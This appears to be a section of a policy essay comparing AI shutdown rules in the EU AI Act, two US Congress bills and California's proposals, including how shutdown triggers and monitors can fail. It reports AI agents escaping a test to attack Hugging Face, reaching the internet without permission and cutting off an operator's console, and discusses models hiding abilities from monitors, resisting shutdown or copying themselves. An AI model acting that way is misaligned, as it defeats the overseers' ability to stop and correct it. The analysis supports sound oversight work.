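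### Europe's stop button

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have made different proposals for who should decide whether to switch off an AI system. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. From December 2027 at the earliest, their makers must design them so that overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, and so that they halt in a safe state. The organisation using the system appoints the overseers, so an employer could stop its own recruitment system, but Article 14 gives it no power over the same model elsewhere. An agent that reorganises an ordinary office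 network probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

To help overseers recognise danger, Article 14 requires that they be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and stay alert to automation bias. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can require that overseers be able to notice abnormal behaviour, but it doesn't give them a method for doing so when they can't judge the system's work.

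### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to whole services. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the sponsor's copy of the text is dated 13 July, eight days before that news. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year.

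These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to keep the weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

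A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earns $500 million a year from its models, the maximum fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue from them. If it earns $50 billion, the maximum fine is about 15% of that daily revenue, and the company might lose more by obeying.

The bill also directs the Secretary to consider gentler measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Officials must consider that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Moving users to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault that made people stop the newer one.

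Of the measures discussed here, this bill has the most detailed list of dangers. A covered incident is any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- the system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism;
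- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The first of these could include accidents. If the network agent used a covered model and its new firewall rule cut off the operator's console, a lawyer might well call that interference with a shutdown order. People can recognise the second by counting deaths or losses, but only after the harm has happened. The third is hard to recognise because, if the concealment succeeds, the monitor has nothing to report.

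All four exclude what happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption makes sense for experiments in which researchers invite a model to resist shutdown, but the Hugging Face attack also began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. A company could answer that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that the exemption ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

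The bill also fits hosted models much better than published ones, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes weights might fall outside it, though a large company that hosts the published model for others could still be covered.

Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to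 study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further.

Kennedy's approach leaves the decision with the people who know the system best and can act soonest, but they lose revenue when they stop it. An official would lose less by stopping the system, but will usually depend on the developer for evidence that anything is wrong.

Paul's objection blocked only the faster route to passage, though Stanciuc (2026) had already reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for voting on its AI bills. In November, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* still described a lack of federal AI rules. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

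### California's plan

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The order doesn't itself require companies to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

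Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists what the experts had to consider, including a switch that an independent organisation would keep testing. Newsom admitted that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

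*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that companies prepare procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The procedures would involve cloud providers and cover training runs and autonomous agents as well as users' access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language news report in Al Bayan. Independent testers would check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state's experts concede that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

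The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the AI. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw their order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

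This would let California act before harm occurs, whereas the emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident. Acting earlier is safer but requires more judgement, because officials must decide whether a catastrophe is imminent.

California also wants developers to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. That would help when a developer knows about an incident but is slow to report it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the agency responsible for the Medicare portal after recording what its agent had done there. A shorter deadline would not reduce the weeks or months before a developer notices an incident.

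The testers may not be fully independent either. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The experts suggest that officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. None of this is binding yet, but legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop what | Who gives the order | What counts as danger |
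|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU (passed, not yet applied) | Overseers, one high-risk system in use | The overseers | Abnormal behaviour that overseers must be able to notice |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Large developers and hosts, their hosted models | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Four kinds of incident, outside testing |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate bill) | Sellers of advanced models, those models | The developer | A system beyond control, in Kennedy's account |
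| California's recommendations (not law) | Large developers, their models, agents and training runs | The developer, then the state | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control |

### Brakes and drivers

Supporters of kill switches often compare them to brakes. Rep. Lieu's office quotes one supporter who calls the House bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate". The supporter argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. That may be good for business, but it weakens the case for the switch as a safeguard. If a switch prevents half of all incidents but encourages companies to deploy three times as many agents, the number of incidents rises by half.

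People also need to know when to switch a system off. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, criticises recent proposals in California and Congress for assuming that somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it.

Commercial stop tools have the same difficulty. A company can build or buy a gateway that sits between its agents and everything they use. The gateway holds the passwords and keys, so an operator can cut off one agent in a second and leave the others working. The operator can also set limits that stop an agent automatically, for instance if it deletes more than 1,000 files in a minute. Such a limit might well halt the network agent at step 87. But it would also halt an agent that was properly clearing out temporary files, and it would not protect the payroll script, because moving a few files to a new server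 wouldn't exceed any limit that anyone had thought to set.

Still, people can agree in advance on some conditions for shutting a system down. SB 1047 would have made developers describe such conditions for their models. A condition works best if staff can check it without judging how dangerous the system is. "Stop the test if an agent reaches the internet without permission" is such a condition, and OpenAI's agents met it on 26 May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. This condition would sometimes stop a harmless test because of a badly configured server, but the engineers would then find out about the server.
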